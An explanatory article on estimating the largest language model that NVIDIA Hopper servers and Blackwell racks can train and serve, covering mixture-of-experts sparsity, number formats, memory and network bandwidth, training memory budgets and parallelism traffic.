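# From Hopper Servers to Blackwell Racks: How to Estimate the Size of Model That Frontier Hardware Allows

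## What "feasible model size" means

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical settings it learns from data. Every parameter takes up memory on a chip, and using it takes arithmetic, so a developer's hardware limits how large a model it can build and offer. Between 2024 and 2026, the largest AI developers moved from NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which work in groups of 8, to its Blackwell racks, in which 72 chips share one fast network and 13 to 20 terabytes of fast memory.

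Reported model sizes have also grown. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the startup Moonshot AI. Reuters relayed the story in *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026) but could not verify it. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu reported in *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) that the developer DeepSeek's next target was 8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's was 5 to 10 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts. Industry estimates put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion and its Fable 5 at about 5 trillion.

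Calling a model size "feasible" on the new racks can mean that a developer can train a model of that size, can afford to run one, or would be making sensible use of its training budget by building one. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Telling them apart takes a few concepts from model design and hardware.

### Total and active parameters

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips represent each token as a list of numbers and multiply it by the parameters of each layer in turn. In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. According to NVIDIA, leading models have converged on another design, mixture of experts (MoE). In an MoE layer, a small component called the router picks a few of the layer's many sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and the layer adds up their results. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from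 late 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them per token.

An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the numbers it has learned, and they determine how much memory it occupies, because every expert must be loaded in case the router picks it. Its active parameters are the ones that process any one token, and they determine most of the arithmetic. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, put the usual rates at about 2 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter to process a token and about 6 to train on it in a blackboard lecture (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*). Training takes more because it adds a backward pass that works out how to adjust each parameter.

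The ratio of total to active parameters is the model's sparsity. It is about 18x for DeepSeek-V3 and about 33x for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. The definition varies between papers. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) defines sparsity as the fraction of parameters that stay inactive, so 8x becomes 0.875 and 30x becomes about 0.967.

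### Bytes, memory and two networks

The memory a parameter takes depends on the number format. FP8 uses 8 bits, or one byte. NVFP4, a format that NVIDIA introduced with Blackwell, uses 4 bits per parameter plus an 8-bit scaling factor shared by every 16 parameters, for a total of 4.5 bits per parameter, or a little over half a byte. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that converting one DeepSeek model from FP8 to NVFP4 reduced accuracy by 1 percent or less on key language tasks.

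The parameters have to be stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside each chip. No single chip has enough HBM for a model with trillions of parameters, so developers spread the model over many chips, which then have to exchange data over two networks of very different speeds. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, defines scale-up networking as the links inside one tightly coupled system and scale-out networking as the links that join such systems into a cluster. The chips on one scale-up network form a scale-up domain, which has 8 chips in a Hopper server and 72 in a Blackwell rack.

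Pope's rule of thumb is that the scale-out network is about 8 times slower than the network inside the rack. The gap is wider for the GB200 NVL72, the earlier of the two Blackwell racks. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 900 gigabytes per second in each direction between chips in the rack and a 400-gigabit link out of it. That link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so it is 18 times slower. The later GB300 rack doubles the speed of the outside link, which halves the gap.

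MoE models are unusually sensitive to this difference. The experts in a layer sit on different chips, and the router may send any token to any expert, so every chip may need to reach every other chip at every layer. Pope pointed out that if one layer spans two racks, about half of the tokens have to cross the slow network. Hopper had the same problem on a smaller scale. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that spreading experts over more than eight H200 GPUs forces them onto the slower scale-out network, which limits the benefit of spreading them.

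### A model with 10 trillion parameters

For example, a hypothetical model with 10 trillion total parameters and about 1.3 trillion active parameters has a sparsity of about 8x. Its total matches the upper end of the sizes that ByteDance and Alibaba are reportedly considering. Its weights (the parameters as stored numbers) take 10 terabytes in FP8 and, at half a byte each, 5 terabytes in NVFP4. Scaling factors raise the NVFP4 figure to about 5.6 terabytes, but 5 is accurate enough for most estimates.

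An H100 server, the standard Hopper machine, has 8 GPUs with a total of 640 gigabytes of HBM, according to the NVIDIA datasheet. NVIDIA lists 13.4 terabytes for a GB200 rack, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the GB300 rack at roughly 20 terabytes.

| Format of the weights | Size | H100 servers needed | Share of one GB200 rack | Share of one GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, half a byte per parameter | 5 TB | 8 | 37% | 25% |
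| NVFP4, with scaling factors | 5.6 TB | 9 | 42% | 28% |
| FP8 | 10 TB | 16 | 75% | 50% |

Eight H100 servers contain 64 GPUs, almost as many as the 72 in a GB200 rack, but each Blackwell GPU has more than twice the memory of an H100. The rack also connects all its GPUs on one fast network, while the eight servers would have to pass data to each other over the slow network. To write text, a model also needs memory for the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that it reads each time it produces a new one. With NVFP4 weights, a GB200 rack has about 8 terabytes left for the cache, and eight H100 servers have almost nothing.

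The compute needed for training depends on the number of active parameters. Training the example model takes about 7.8 trillion FLOP per token, while a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would take 60 trillion. A 10-trillion-parameter model as sparse as V4-Pro would have only about 300 billion active parameters and would need less than a quarter of the example's compute. Knowing that a model has 10 trillion parameters therefore helps a good deal in estimating its memory needs but very little in estimating its training compute.

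### Three limits behind one word

A model's weights can fit in a rack without the model being feasible. Much of the older discussion was only about whether a developer could pretrain the model, which is the first and longest stage of learning, on a large body of text and other data. Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc (2023) concluded that training a 100-trillion-parameter model was feasible if each GPU had a secondary memory pool of up to about a terabyte, but this finding covered only training. When the A100, the chip before Hopper, was current, SemiAnalysis judged feasibility by training time and money, and estimated that a 10-trillion-parameter model would need more than two years on a million A100s.

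Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, turn the pretraining test into a formal condition. A developer can train a model on a given cluster within a given time only if

6 × active parameters × training tokens ≤ peak FLOP/s per chip × number of chips × training time × utilization × goodput.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model requires. Goodput is the share of time the cluster spends training rather than saving its state or recovering from failures. The condition uses the best layout that fits in each chip's memory. For the example model, the left side grows by 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP with every trillion training tokens. The right side depends on the model's design, because a sparser model spends more of its time on communication, which lowers its utilization.

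A developer may pass this test and still be unable to run the model fast and cheaply enough. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, as The Decoder reported. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's description of it as "a very large and compute-intensive model" that did not replace GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers in the long term. The case shows that a developer can finish a model and then hesitate to serve it, but it does not show where the limit lay, because a model's price can differ from its running cost and OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's size.

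Speed is a large part of the problem. A developer can always find enough memory by pipelining, which puts successive layers on successive servers, but each token then has to pass through the servers one after another. Pope told Dwarkesh Podcast that pipelining solves the capacity problem, while a larger scale-up domain helps with the bandwidth problem. Chips of many generations take around 20 milliseconds to read all of their HBM. If the example model filled eight H100 servers, each new token would wait about 160 milliseconds for memory alone, which allows about six tokens per second. The chips in a GB200 rack all read at once, at a combined 576 terabytes per second, so they can read 5 terabytes in about 9 milliseconds.

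Developers need that speed for training as well as for serving paying customers. After pretraining, they improve models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at tasks and learns from the results. It has to write out every attempt token by token, so a model that runs slowly is also slow to improve. Pope guesses that developers divide their computing about equally among pretraining, RL and serving users. The guess rests on a rule of thumb about minimizing total cost, since the labs publish no such figures. If it is roughly right, about two thirds of the computing goes to stages in which the model has to run at scale.

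The remaining test is whether the size makes the best use of the training budget. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which a model is compute-optimal if it reaches the lowest loss (prediction error) of all models trained with the same amount of computing. With a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so beyond some size, making the model larger raises its loss. The paper also finds that as a model gains experts, the best number of active parameters falls and the best number of training tokens rises, while the memory requirement grows.

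Sarkar and colleagues show how much this answer can differ from what a cluster can do. When they counted only the arithmetic, their fitted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to 98.5 percent inactive (about 67x), the limit of their data. They then set a budget of four B200 servers for five days. Beyond 96 percent (25x), the cluster could not do the arithmetic that the supposedly best model needed, and the best model it could train had an intermediate sparsity. Their scaling law comes from models of at most 79 billion total parameters, so the exact percentages should not carry over to 10 trillion, though the conflict between the two calculations probably does.

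The feasible model size is the smallest of the three limits. A developer cannot finish training a model above the pretraining limit in the time it has, and will struggle to sell a model above the serving limit or put it through RL. A model above the compute-optimal size will perform worse than a smaller one trained for longer on the same budget. Some of these limits are firmer than others. A longer training run can raise the pretraining limit, a higher price can raise the serving limit, and a model modestly off the compute-optimal size may be only slightly worse.

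The limits also apply to different parameter counts. Memory limits total parameters and arithmetic limits active ones, so a forecaster has to use the model's sparsity to convert between them. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) proposes that designers first choose the largest total that fits in memory, then increase the number of active experts until they use up the inference budget. This procedure leads to the largest model that can be served, whether or not the training budget justifies one that large.

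Vendors have little reason to draw these distinctions. When NVIDIA (2024) announced Blackwell, it promised training and real-time inference (running a finished model) in a single phrase, for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. That phrase left out the sparsity, number of racks and price per token, which are needed to check the claim.

### The order of the calculation

An estimate can consider the limits one at a time. The early steps use specifications that NVIDIA publishes, while the later ones rely on budgets and model sizes that developers mostly keep private, so the later steps are less certain.

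1. Read the hardware: how much memory one scale-up domain holds, how fast its chips read that memory, and how fast data moves inside and outside the domain.
2. Check whether a cluster of such domains can pretrain the model, given the memory that training needs and the traffic between chips.
3. Replace peak speeds with the training speeds that NVIDIA and others have measured.
4. Check whether the model can run fast and cheaply enough for users, for long chains of reasoning and for RL.
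5. Work out how many active parameters the training budget justifies, and convert that into a total.
6. Compare the answer with models whose sizes are public, and with the better estimates for those whose sizes are not.
7. Date the result. Racks need time to arrive in volume, and pretraining alone typically lasts three to six months, according to the Financial Times report that Reuters carried.
8. Repeat the calculation for the hardware that comes after Blackwell.

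## Reading the hardware: what one group of connected chips holds and moves

The estimate starts with how much one scale-up domain can hold and how fast it can move data. The table gives these figures for three of NVIDIA's 8-chip servers and its two Blackwell racks. A chip means one GPU package, and link speeds count one direction only. FLOP/s figures are dense, the rate available to ordinary model arithmetic.

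| System | Chips per domain | HBM per chip | HBM per domain | HBM bandwidth per chip | NVLink per chip | Scale-out per chip | FP8 per chip | FP4 per chip | Power per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 2 PFLOP/s | none | 5.6 kW (GPUs only) |
| H200 server | 8 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 2 PFLOP/s | none | 5.6 kW (GPUs only) |
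| B200 server | 8 | 180 GB | 1.44 TB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 4.5 PFLOP/s | 9 PFLOP/s | 14.3 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 186 GB | 13.4 TB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 5 PFLOP/s | 10 PFLOP/s | about 120 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 278 GB | 20 TB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 5 PFLOP/s | 15 PFLOP/s | up to 142 kW |

NVLink is NVIDIA's name for its scale-up links, and a PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second. All figures except power come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, which describes the machines the firm uses for its benchmarks. The power figures come from NVIDIA and don't all cover the same equipment. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 700 watts for a Hopper GPU, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the server's processors, fans and network cards. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) gives a maximum for the whole server.

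Hopper chips have no FP4 arithmetic. A developer can store weights in four bits on an H100 to save memory, but the chip has to multiply them in a larger format.

A GB200 chip has about 2.3 times the memory of an H100, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 2.5 times the FP8 speed. A GB200 domain also has nine times as many chips as an H100 domain, so its total memory, memory bandwidth and FP8 speed are 21 to 23 times as high.

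### From the specification sheet to a usable number

Anyone who copies figures straight from a vendor's page will get some of them wrong, often by a factor of two. Most of the ways this can happen apply to the GB300 rack.

| GB300 NVL72 | Figure NVIDIA publishes | Figure to use | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 1,440 PFLOP/s | 1,080 PFLOP/s | sparse against dense |
| FP8 speed | 720 PFLOP/s | 360 PFLOP/s | sparse against dense |
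| NVLink, whole rack | 130 TB/s | 65 TB/s | two directions against one |
| Scale-out network, whole rack | 14.4 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s | two directions against one |
| HBM per GPU | 288 GB | about 279 GB | installed against usable |
| "Fast memory" | 37 TB | 20 TB | includes memory attached to the CPUs |

**Sparse and dense.** A sparse FLOP/s figure assumes that two of every four parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, say that no one uses this feature and that the dense figure reflects real performance. This sparsity is unrelated to that of an MoE model, whose active experts need ordinary dense arithmetic. The H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s is both its dense speed in FP8 and its sparse speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

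Sparse figures can also hide an improvement. NVIDIA lists 1,440 PFLOP/s of sparse FP4 for both Blackwell racks, although the dense figure rose from 720 to 1,080. Specialists also quote sparse figures. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives the GB300 rack 360 PFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, which is the sparse figure; the dense one is 180. The paper's benchmark replaces arithmetic with pauses whose length depends on each vendor's peak speed. If it used the sparse figure, the pauses for compute-bound work were half as long as they should have been, which made communication look like a larger share of training time than it is.

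**One-way and two-way bandwidth.** NVIDIA lists NVLink bandwidth for a Blackwell chip as 1.8 terabytes per second, the sum of the 900 gigabytes per second it can send and the 900 it can receive. Network cards are usually rated in one direction. Dividing 1.8 terabytes by a card's 50 gigabytes therefore gives a ratio of 36 between the fast and slow networks of a GB200 rack, when the true ratio is 18. NVIDIA isn't consistent even for network cards. Its page for the HGX B200 server lists 0.8 terabytes per second of networking, which counts both directions, since eight 400-gigabit cards carry 0.4 each way.

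A measurement supports planning with the one-way figure. The cloud company Verda (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, ran an all-reduce across all 72 GPUs of a rack. This operation adds up numbers held on many chips and gives every chip the total. The test's standard measure of link speed averaged 837 gigabytes per second and ranged from about 727 to 919, depending on message size.

**Packages and dies.** A Blackwell package contains two compute dies, joined by a 10-terabyte-per-second link, and software treats them as one GPU. Hopper has a single die. FP8 speed per die rose only from 2 to 2.5 PFLOP/s, so most of the gain per package came from the second die. Some analysts count a rack's 144 dies instead of its 72 packages and give each die half a package's speed and memory. This works, but multiplying 144 dies by the package speed of 5 PFLOP/s overstates the rack's speed by a factor of two.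 NVIDIA added to the confusion in 2025 by giving the name NVL144 to a 72-package rack of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, though it later dropped the name.

**Installed and usable memory.** NVIDIA advertises 288 gigabytes of HBM for GB300, but its page on partitioning GPUs lists 279 gigabytes for the chip in the rack and 270 in an 8-chip server. For GB200 in the rack, the corresponding figures are 192 and 186. The rack totals of 13.4 and 20 terabytes reflect usable memory, because 72 × 186 gigabytes is 13.4 terabytes and 72 × 278 is 20.0.

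Multiplying back in this way is a good check on secondary sources. Verda's table lists a GB200 chip at 129 gigabytes, which would give the rack only 9.3 terabytes, so the entry must be a mistake.

NVIDIA's "fast memory" figure includes 17 terabytes of ordinary memory attached to the rack's CPUs. This memory supplies 14 terabytes per second in total, against 576 for the HBM, so reading all of it once would take about 1.2 seconds. It can hold data that the model needs only occasionally, but a forecaster should not count it as room for weights that the chips read for every token.

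These corrections also help explain vendors' comparisons. NVIDIA says the GB300 rack has 70 times the FP4 performance of an H100 server. The rack has 9 times as many chips, each chip is 2.5 times as fast in FP8, and switching from FP8 to FP4 triples the speed of a GB300 chip. Multiplied together, these factors give about 68. When both systems use FP8, the rack is about 23 times as fast. In the same announcement, NVIDIA claims 30 times the HBM. That figure needs no correction, since the rack has 20 terabytes and the server has 0.64, a ratio of 31.

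### How long a chip takes to read its memory

Dividing a chip's HBM capacity by its memory bandwidth gives the time it needs to read all of its HBM once. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds (80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second), slightly more than Pope's figure of about 20, and an H200 takes 29. A GB200 chip takes 24 milliseconds and a GB300 chip 36 based on installed memory, or 23 and 35 based on usable memory.

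GB300 is slower because NVIDIA enlarged its memory without adding bandwidth. HBM comes in stacks of memory layers that share one set of data lines to the chip. Both Blackwell versions have eight stacks, with 3 gigabytes per layer. GB200 uses stacks of 8 layers, for a total of 192 gigabytes, and GB300 uses stacks of 12, for 288. The extra layers share the same 8,192 data lines, so the bandwidth stays at 8 terabytes per second.

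A GB300 rack has more memory than a GB200 rack but reads it no faster. For the example model, either rack takes 9 milliseconds to read the NVFP4 weights and about 17 to read the FP8 weights. With FP8 weights, a GB200 rack has 3.4 terabytes left for the KV cache and a GB300 rack has 10.

A developer could instead use the larger rack to run a larger model, but every additional terabyte of weights adds about 1.7 milliseconds to each pass, which limits how fast the model can generate text.

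Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. For each byte it reads from HBM, a GB200 chip can do 1,250 FP4 operations and a GB300 chip can do 1,875. Work that uses the same weights for many tokens at once, such as processing a long prompt, can use the extra operations. Generating one token at a time for each user benefits much less, because the chips spend more of their time waiting for memory.

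### The same ratio, nine times the chips

On an H100, NVLink is 9 times as fast as the scale-out network (450 against 50 gigabytes per second). The ratio rises to 18 in B200 servers and GB200 racks, which doubled NVLink's speed but kept the 400-gigabit network cards. Faster network cards in GB300 bring the ratio back to 9.

By this measure, Blackwell's fast links are no faster relative to the slow ones than Hopper's were. The improvement is that more chips share them. Suppose a developer spreads the experts of one layer over 64 chips, and each chip sends data evenly to the other 63. On H100 servers, 56 of those 63 chips are in other servers, so 89 percent of the data has to use the 50-gigabyte network. Each chip can then send only about 56 gigabytes per second, however fast its NVLink is. In a GB200 or GB300 rack, all the data stays on NVLink, and each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second,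 16 times as much.

The B200 server is a useful control because it has Blackwell chips and Blackwell's NVLink, but only eight chips per domain and the old 400-gigabit cards. For this traffic it moves about 56 gigabytes per second per chip, no better than an H100. A forecaster who learns that a developer has "Blackwell" therefore still needs to know whether it bought eight-chip servers or racks. The servers have more memory and computing power than Hopper servers, but an MoE model spread across several of them still depends on the slow network.

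The ratio still matters for data that has to leave the rack. A GB200 rack is less well balanced for such traffic than a Hopper server was. Verda also notes that data from a GB200 network card has to pass through the Grace CPU to reach the GPU. In GB300, a separate switch avoids most of that detour.

### Why 72 chips fit in one rack

An NVL72 rack contains 9 switch trays and 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two Grace CPUs. According to a Hot Chips (2025) tutorial, the switch trays sit in the middle, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. Cartridges of copper cable down the back of the rack connect the compute trays to the switch trays. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* puts the rack's weight at 1.36 tonnes.

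The number 72 comes from the switches. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* explains the wiring:

1. Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, and each connection carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, for a total of 900.
2. Each of the 9 switch trays holds two switch chips, so the rack has 18 switch chips.
3. Every GPU runs one connection to every switch chip.
4. Each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU.

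Data passes between any two of the 72 GPUs through a single switch chip, at the same speed for every pair. The GPUs have 1,296 connections in total, which fill all 1,296 switch ports, so a larger domain would need switches with more ports or a second layer of switches. NVIDIA says that this generation of NVLink can join up to 576 GPUs, but the NVL72 racks that developers have bought join only 72, so estimates should use 72.

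Copper explains why the chips have to be so close together. It is cheap and needs no power of its own, but it carries signals at these speeds only over short distances. NVIDIA therefore had to put 72 GPUs, their CPUs and the switches within reach of one set of cables. (It also described a version of GB200 that spreads them over two racks.)

The resulting heat is more than air can easily carry away, so liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs, while fans cool the network cards and storage. NVIDIA's *Hardware* gives about 120 kilowatts for a GB200 rack, and Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists 125 to 135 kilowatts for Supermicro's version. A GB300 rack needs up to 142 kilowatts.

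The racks do not use much more power per chip than servers do. Nine B200 servers also hold 72 GPUs and draw up to 129 kilowatts, about the same as a GB200 rack, but an operator can spread them around a hall. Racks need new buildings and cooling systems because they concentrate that power in one place. At 142 kilowatts per rack, 100 megawatts can run about 700 GB300 racks, or 50,000 GPUs (100,000 dies), before allowing for the network between racks, storage and cooling.

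### Large domains before Blackwell

Google was connecting many more than 8 chips long before NVIDIA built its racks. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, trace the practice to 2017 and the second generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU. The seventh generation, Ironwood, has the same 192 gigabytes of HBM per chip as GB200 and about 10 percent lower peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so it takes roughly 27 milliseconds to read all of its memory.

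A rack of 64 Ironwood chips has about 12 terabytes of memory, close to the capacity of a GB200 rack. Optical links extend the same network beyond the rack, so 256 chips can form one group with about 49 terabytes, as much as 3.7 GB200 racks. The example model would take up a fifth of that memory in FP8. The largest possible group, or pod, has 9,216 chips and 1.8 petabytes, though Google offered groups of 4 to 2,048 chips at the time of the SemiAnalysis report. Very large groups are harder to keep running because a fault in any part can interrupt the whole job.

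Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra server connects 64 of the company's own chips and has about 6 terabytes of HBM, more than nine times as much as an H100 server and less than half as much as a GB200 rack. The example model would fit at half a byte per parameter, with about 1 terabyte to spare.

An Ironwood pod has far more memory than a Blackwell rack, but each of its chips links directly to six neighbors instead of connecting to all the others through switches. The links form a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so data for a distant chip has to travel through the links in between.

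How much this slows communication depends on the traffic. Suppose 256 chips form a 4 × 8 × 8 block and each sends data evenly to all the others, as in the 64-chip case above. Half of all the data then has to cross the middle of the block, where 64 links, each carrying 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, connect the two halves. Each chip can therefore send about 100 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 in an NVL72 rack. The same calculation gives about 200 for a 64-chip cube.

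This is a rough bound for an unfavorable pattern. Google can rewire the torus to shorten the longest routes, and a developer can arrange its experts so that most traffic stays between nearby chips. Even so, the bound means that a terabyte of memory in a TPU pod is not interchangeable with one in a Blackwell rack for an MoE model.

The limit of 0.64 to 1.1 terabytes per domain therefore applied to developers that relied on Hopper, and less or not at all to those with other chips. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and according to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs. For these developers, the arrival of Blackwell racks is a weaker guide to when large models became practical.

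## Checking whether a model can be pretrained: memory and traffic between chips

In FP8, the example model's weights fill half of a GB300 rack's memory. Pretraining needs far more memory, because the chips also have to store the data used to update each parameter.

### The training memory budget

During training, the chips run text through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. The backward pass produces a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and amount to adjust it. An optimizer turns the gradients into updates. Adam, the standard choice, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Because each update is tiny, the chips also keep a precise master copy of the weights alongside the rounded copy they use for arithmetic.

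| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Master weights | 4 | 40 TB |
| Two optimizer values | 8 | 80 TB |
| Gradients | 2 to 4 | 20 to 40 TB |
| Working weights | 2 | 20 TB |
| Total | 16 to 18 | 160 to 180 TB |

The first two rows come to 12 bytes per parameter, or 120 terabytes for the example. That much data fills about 190 H100 servers, 9 GB200 racks or 6 GB300 racks. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 bytes per parameter for its estimates. At that size, one copy takes 250 servers, 12 GB200 racks or 8 GB300 racks. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, that work out to 18 bytes per parameter.

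Developers can reduce this memory budget by storing the two optimizer values in two bytes each, which saves 40 terabytes. When a cluster trains several copies of the model side by side, the copies can also share one set of master weights and optimizer values, so each extra copy adds only about 6 bytes per parameter.

The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until the backward pass uses them. Activations grow with the number of tokens on each chip and can take more memory than everything else combined. In NVIDIA's breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, they took 131 of the 200 gigabytes per GPU. Recomputing the less compute-intensive ones during the backward pass, instead of storing them, saved 42 gigabytes. Moving master weights and optimizer values to the CPUs' memory between updates saved another 15 to 20 gigabytes and added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each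 training step. The chips need this data only once per step, so the CPU memory's low speed matters little.

A practical layout can far exceed the minimum. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of an NVIDIA model with 2 trillion total and 130 billion active parameters on 512 GB300 GPUs, each of which had 272 GB of memory in use. At 16 bytes per parameter, weights, gradients and optimizer values took up only about 63 GB of that. The rest was activations, communication buffers and memory that the software had reserved. With the same number of parameters per GPU, the example model, which has five times as many parameters, would take 2,560 GPUs, or 40 racks with 64 GPUs in use in each. A developer short of racks could use fewer by recomputing more activations.

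Large clusters have enough memory for either figure. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 8,000 terabytes of HBM, enough to hold the 160 terabytes 50 times over. Similarly, Xu and colleagues estimate that 102 H100s could hold the data structures for training Llama 3.1 405B, but that training it on 15.6 trillion tokens in 60 days would take about 18,500 running at 40 percent of peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

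Under the same assumptions, the example model needs about 2,500 H100s for memory and 59,000 for arithmetic. The ratio between the two falls from about 180 to 24 because an MoE model adds memory without adding arithmetic. With V4-Pro's sparsity, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need only about 14,000 H100s for arithmetic, less than 6 times the number it needs for memory. Memory still does not set the limit, but it comes closer as models get sparser.

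### What each way of splitting the model sends

The harder problem is moving data among the thousand or more chips that hold one copy of the model. Developers combine four ways of dividing the work, and each creates its own traffic between chips.

| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results for every token | About twice per layer, in each pass | Scale-up domain |
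| Expert parallelism | Some of each layer's experts | Tokens to their experts, then results back | Twice per MoE layer, in each pass | Scale-up domain |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | The output of its last layer | Once per boundary, in each pass | Either network |
| Data parallelism | Its share of a complete copy | Gradients | Once per training step | Either network |

In tensor parallelism, each chip multiplies by its own slice of the weights and gets a partial result. The group has to add up the partial results with an all-reduce before any chip can continue. Xu and colleagues use Llama 3.1 405B as an example, which represents each token as 16,384 numbers. For 8,192 tokens at two bytes per number, the result is 268 megabytes, and each chip in a group of eight sends 470 megabytes during the all-reduce. This takes about 1 millisecond over an H100's NVLink and more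 than 9 milliseconds over the scale-out network. With two all-reduces in each of 126 layers, a single forward pass would spend about 0.26 seconds on them over NVLink and 2.4 seconds over the scale-out network.

Pipeline parallelism sends the same 268 megabytes only between one group of layers and the next, which takes about 5 milliseconds even on the slow network. Meta used both methods for Llama, with tensor parallelism across 8 GPUs and 16 pipeline stages. Pipelining leaves some GPUs idle, because later stages wait while the pipeline fills, earlier stages wait while it drains, and the slowest stage limits the speed of all the others.

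Tensor parallelism suits experts poorly because it would slice their already small matrices into pieces too small to multiply efficiently. Developers therefore place whole experts on different chips. Each MoE layer then needs two exchanges between chips, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so it needs 116 exchanges in the forward pass and as many again in the backward pass. The amount each chip sends depends mainly on how many tokens it has and how many experts each token visits, so spreading the experts over more chips adds little traffic per chip, as long as all the chips share the fast network.

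Data parallelism moves the most data at once but the least often. One copy of the example's gradients takes up 20 terabytes at two bytes per gradient. When the copy is spread over 2,560 GB300 GPUs, each GPU sends about 16 gigabytes, which takes 0.16 seconds on the scale-out network. The chips can send most of it while they compute. NVIDIA recommends the same division for its GB300 racks, keeping tensor and expert traffic inside the rack and sending gradients between racks.

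### One expert exchange in numbers

Expert traffic is the part that changes most between Hopper and Blackwell racks. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, work out one exchange for Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model whose MoE layers have 128 experts and send each token to 8 of them. They spread the experts over 64 GPUs of a GB200 rack, two to a GPU. With 1,024 tokens on each GPU, chosen here to make the numbers concrete, one layer goes as follows:

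1. The router picks 8 experts for each token, so every GPU has 8,192 token copies to send. Each copy is 4,096 numbers.
2. The GPUs dispatch the copies in a four-bit format, 17 megabytes per GPU.
3. Each GPU runs the copies it has received through its two experts.
4. The GPUs return the results at two bytes per number, 67 megabytes per GPU.

At 900 gigabytes per second, sending 84 megabytes takes 93 microseconds. By the paper's formula, the experts' arithmetic takes about 10 microseconds at the GB200's peak FP4 speed, so communication takes about 9 times as long.

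That ratio is probably too high, because the formula counts one weight matrix per expert and experts of this type have three. Counting all three brings the ratio down to about 3. The calculation is also for running a model, and training uses larger number formats. The next table repeats it for training in FP8, with one byte per number sent out and two per number sent back, and compares a rack with eight-GPU servers.

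| 64 GPUs, one layer, forward pass | Eight H100 servers | Eight B200 servers | One GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data each GPU sends | 101 MB | 101 MB | 101 MB |
| Share that leaves the scale-up domain | 89% | 89% | none |
| Time to send it | 1.8 ms | 1.8 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic at peak speed | 0.15 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Communication relative to arithmetic | 12x | 26x | 1.8x |

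B200 servers do worst because their chips are faster than Hopper's while their scale-out network is the same.

The number of tokens cancels out of the ratio, and so does the length of each token's list of numbers. What remains is

communication ÷ arithmetic = (3 × chip FLOP/s) ÷ (6 × expert width × network speed),

where the 3 is bytes per number, out and back, and the width is the size of the expert's inner layer, 1,536 for Qwen3-235B. Processing more tokens at a time therefore does not help, since traffic and arithmetic grow together. A developer can only use faster links or wider experts.

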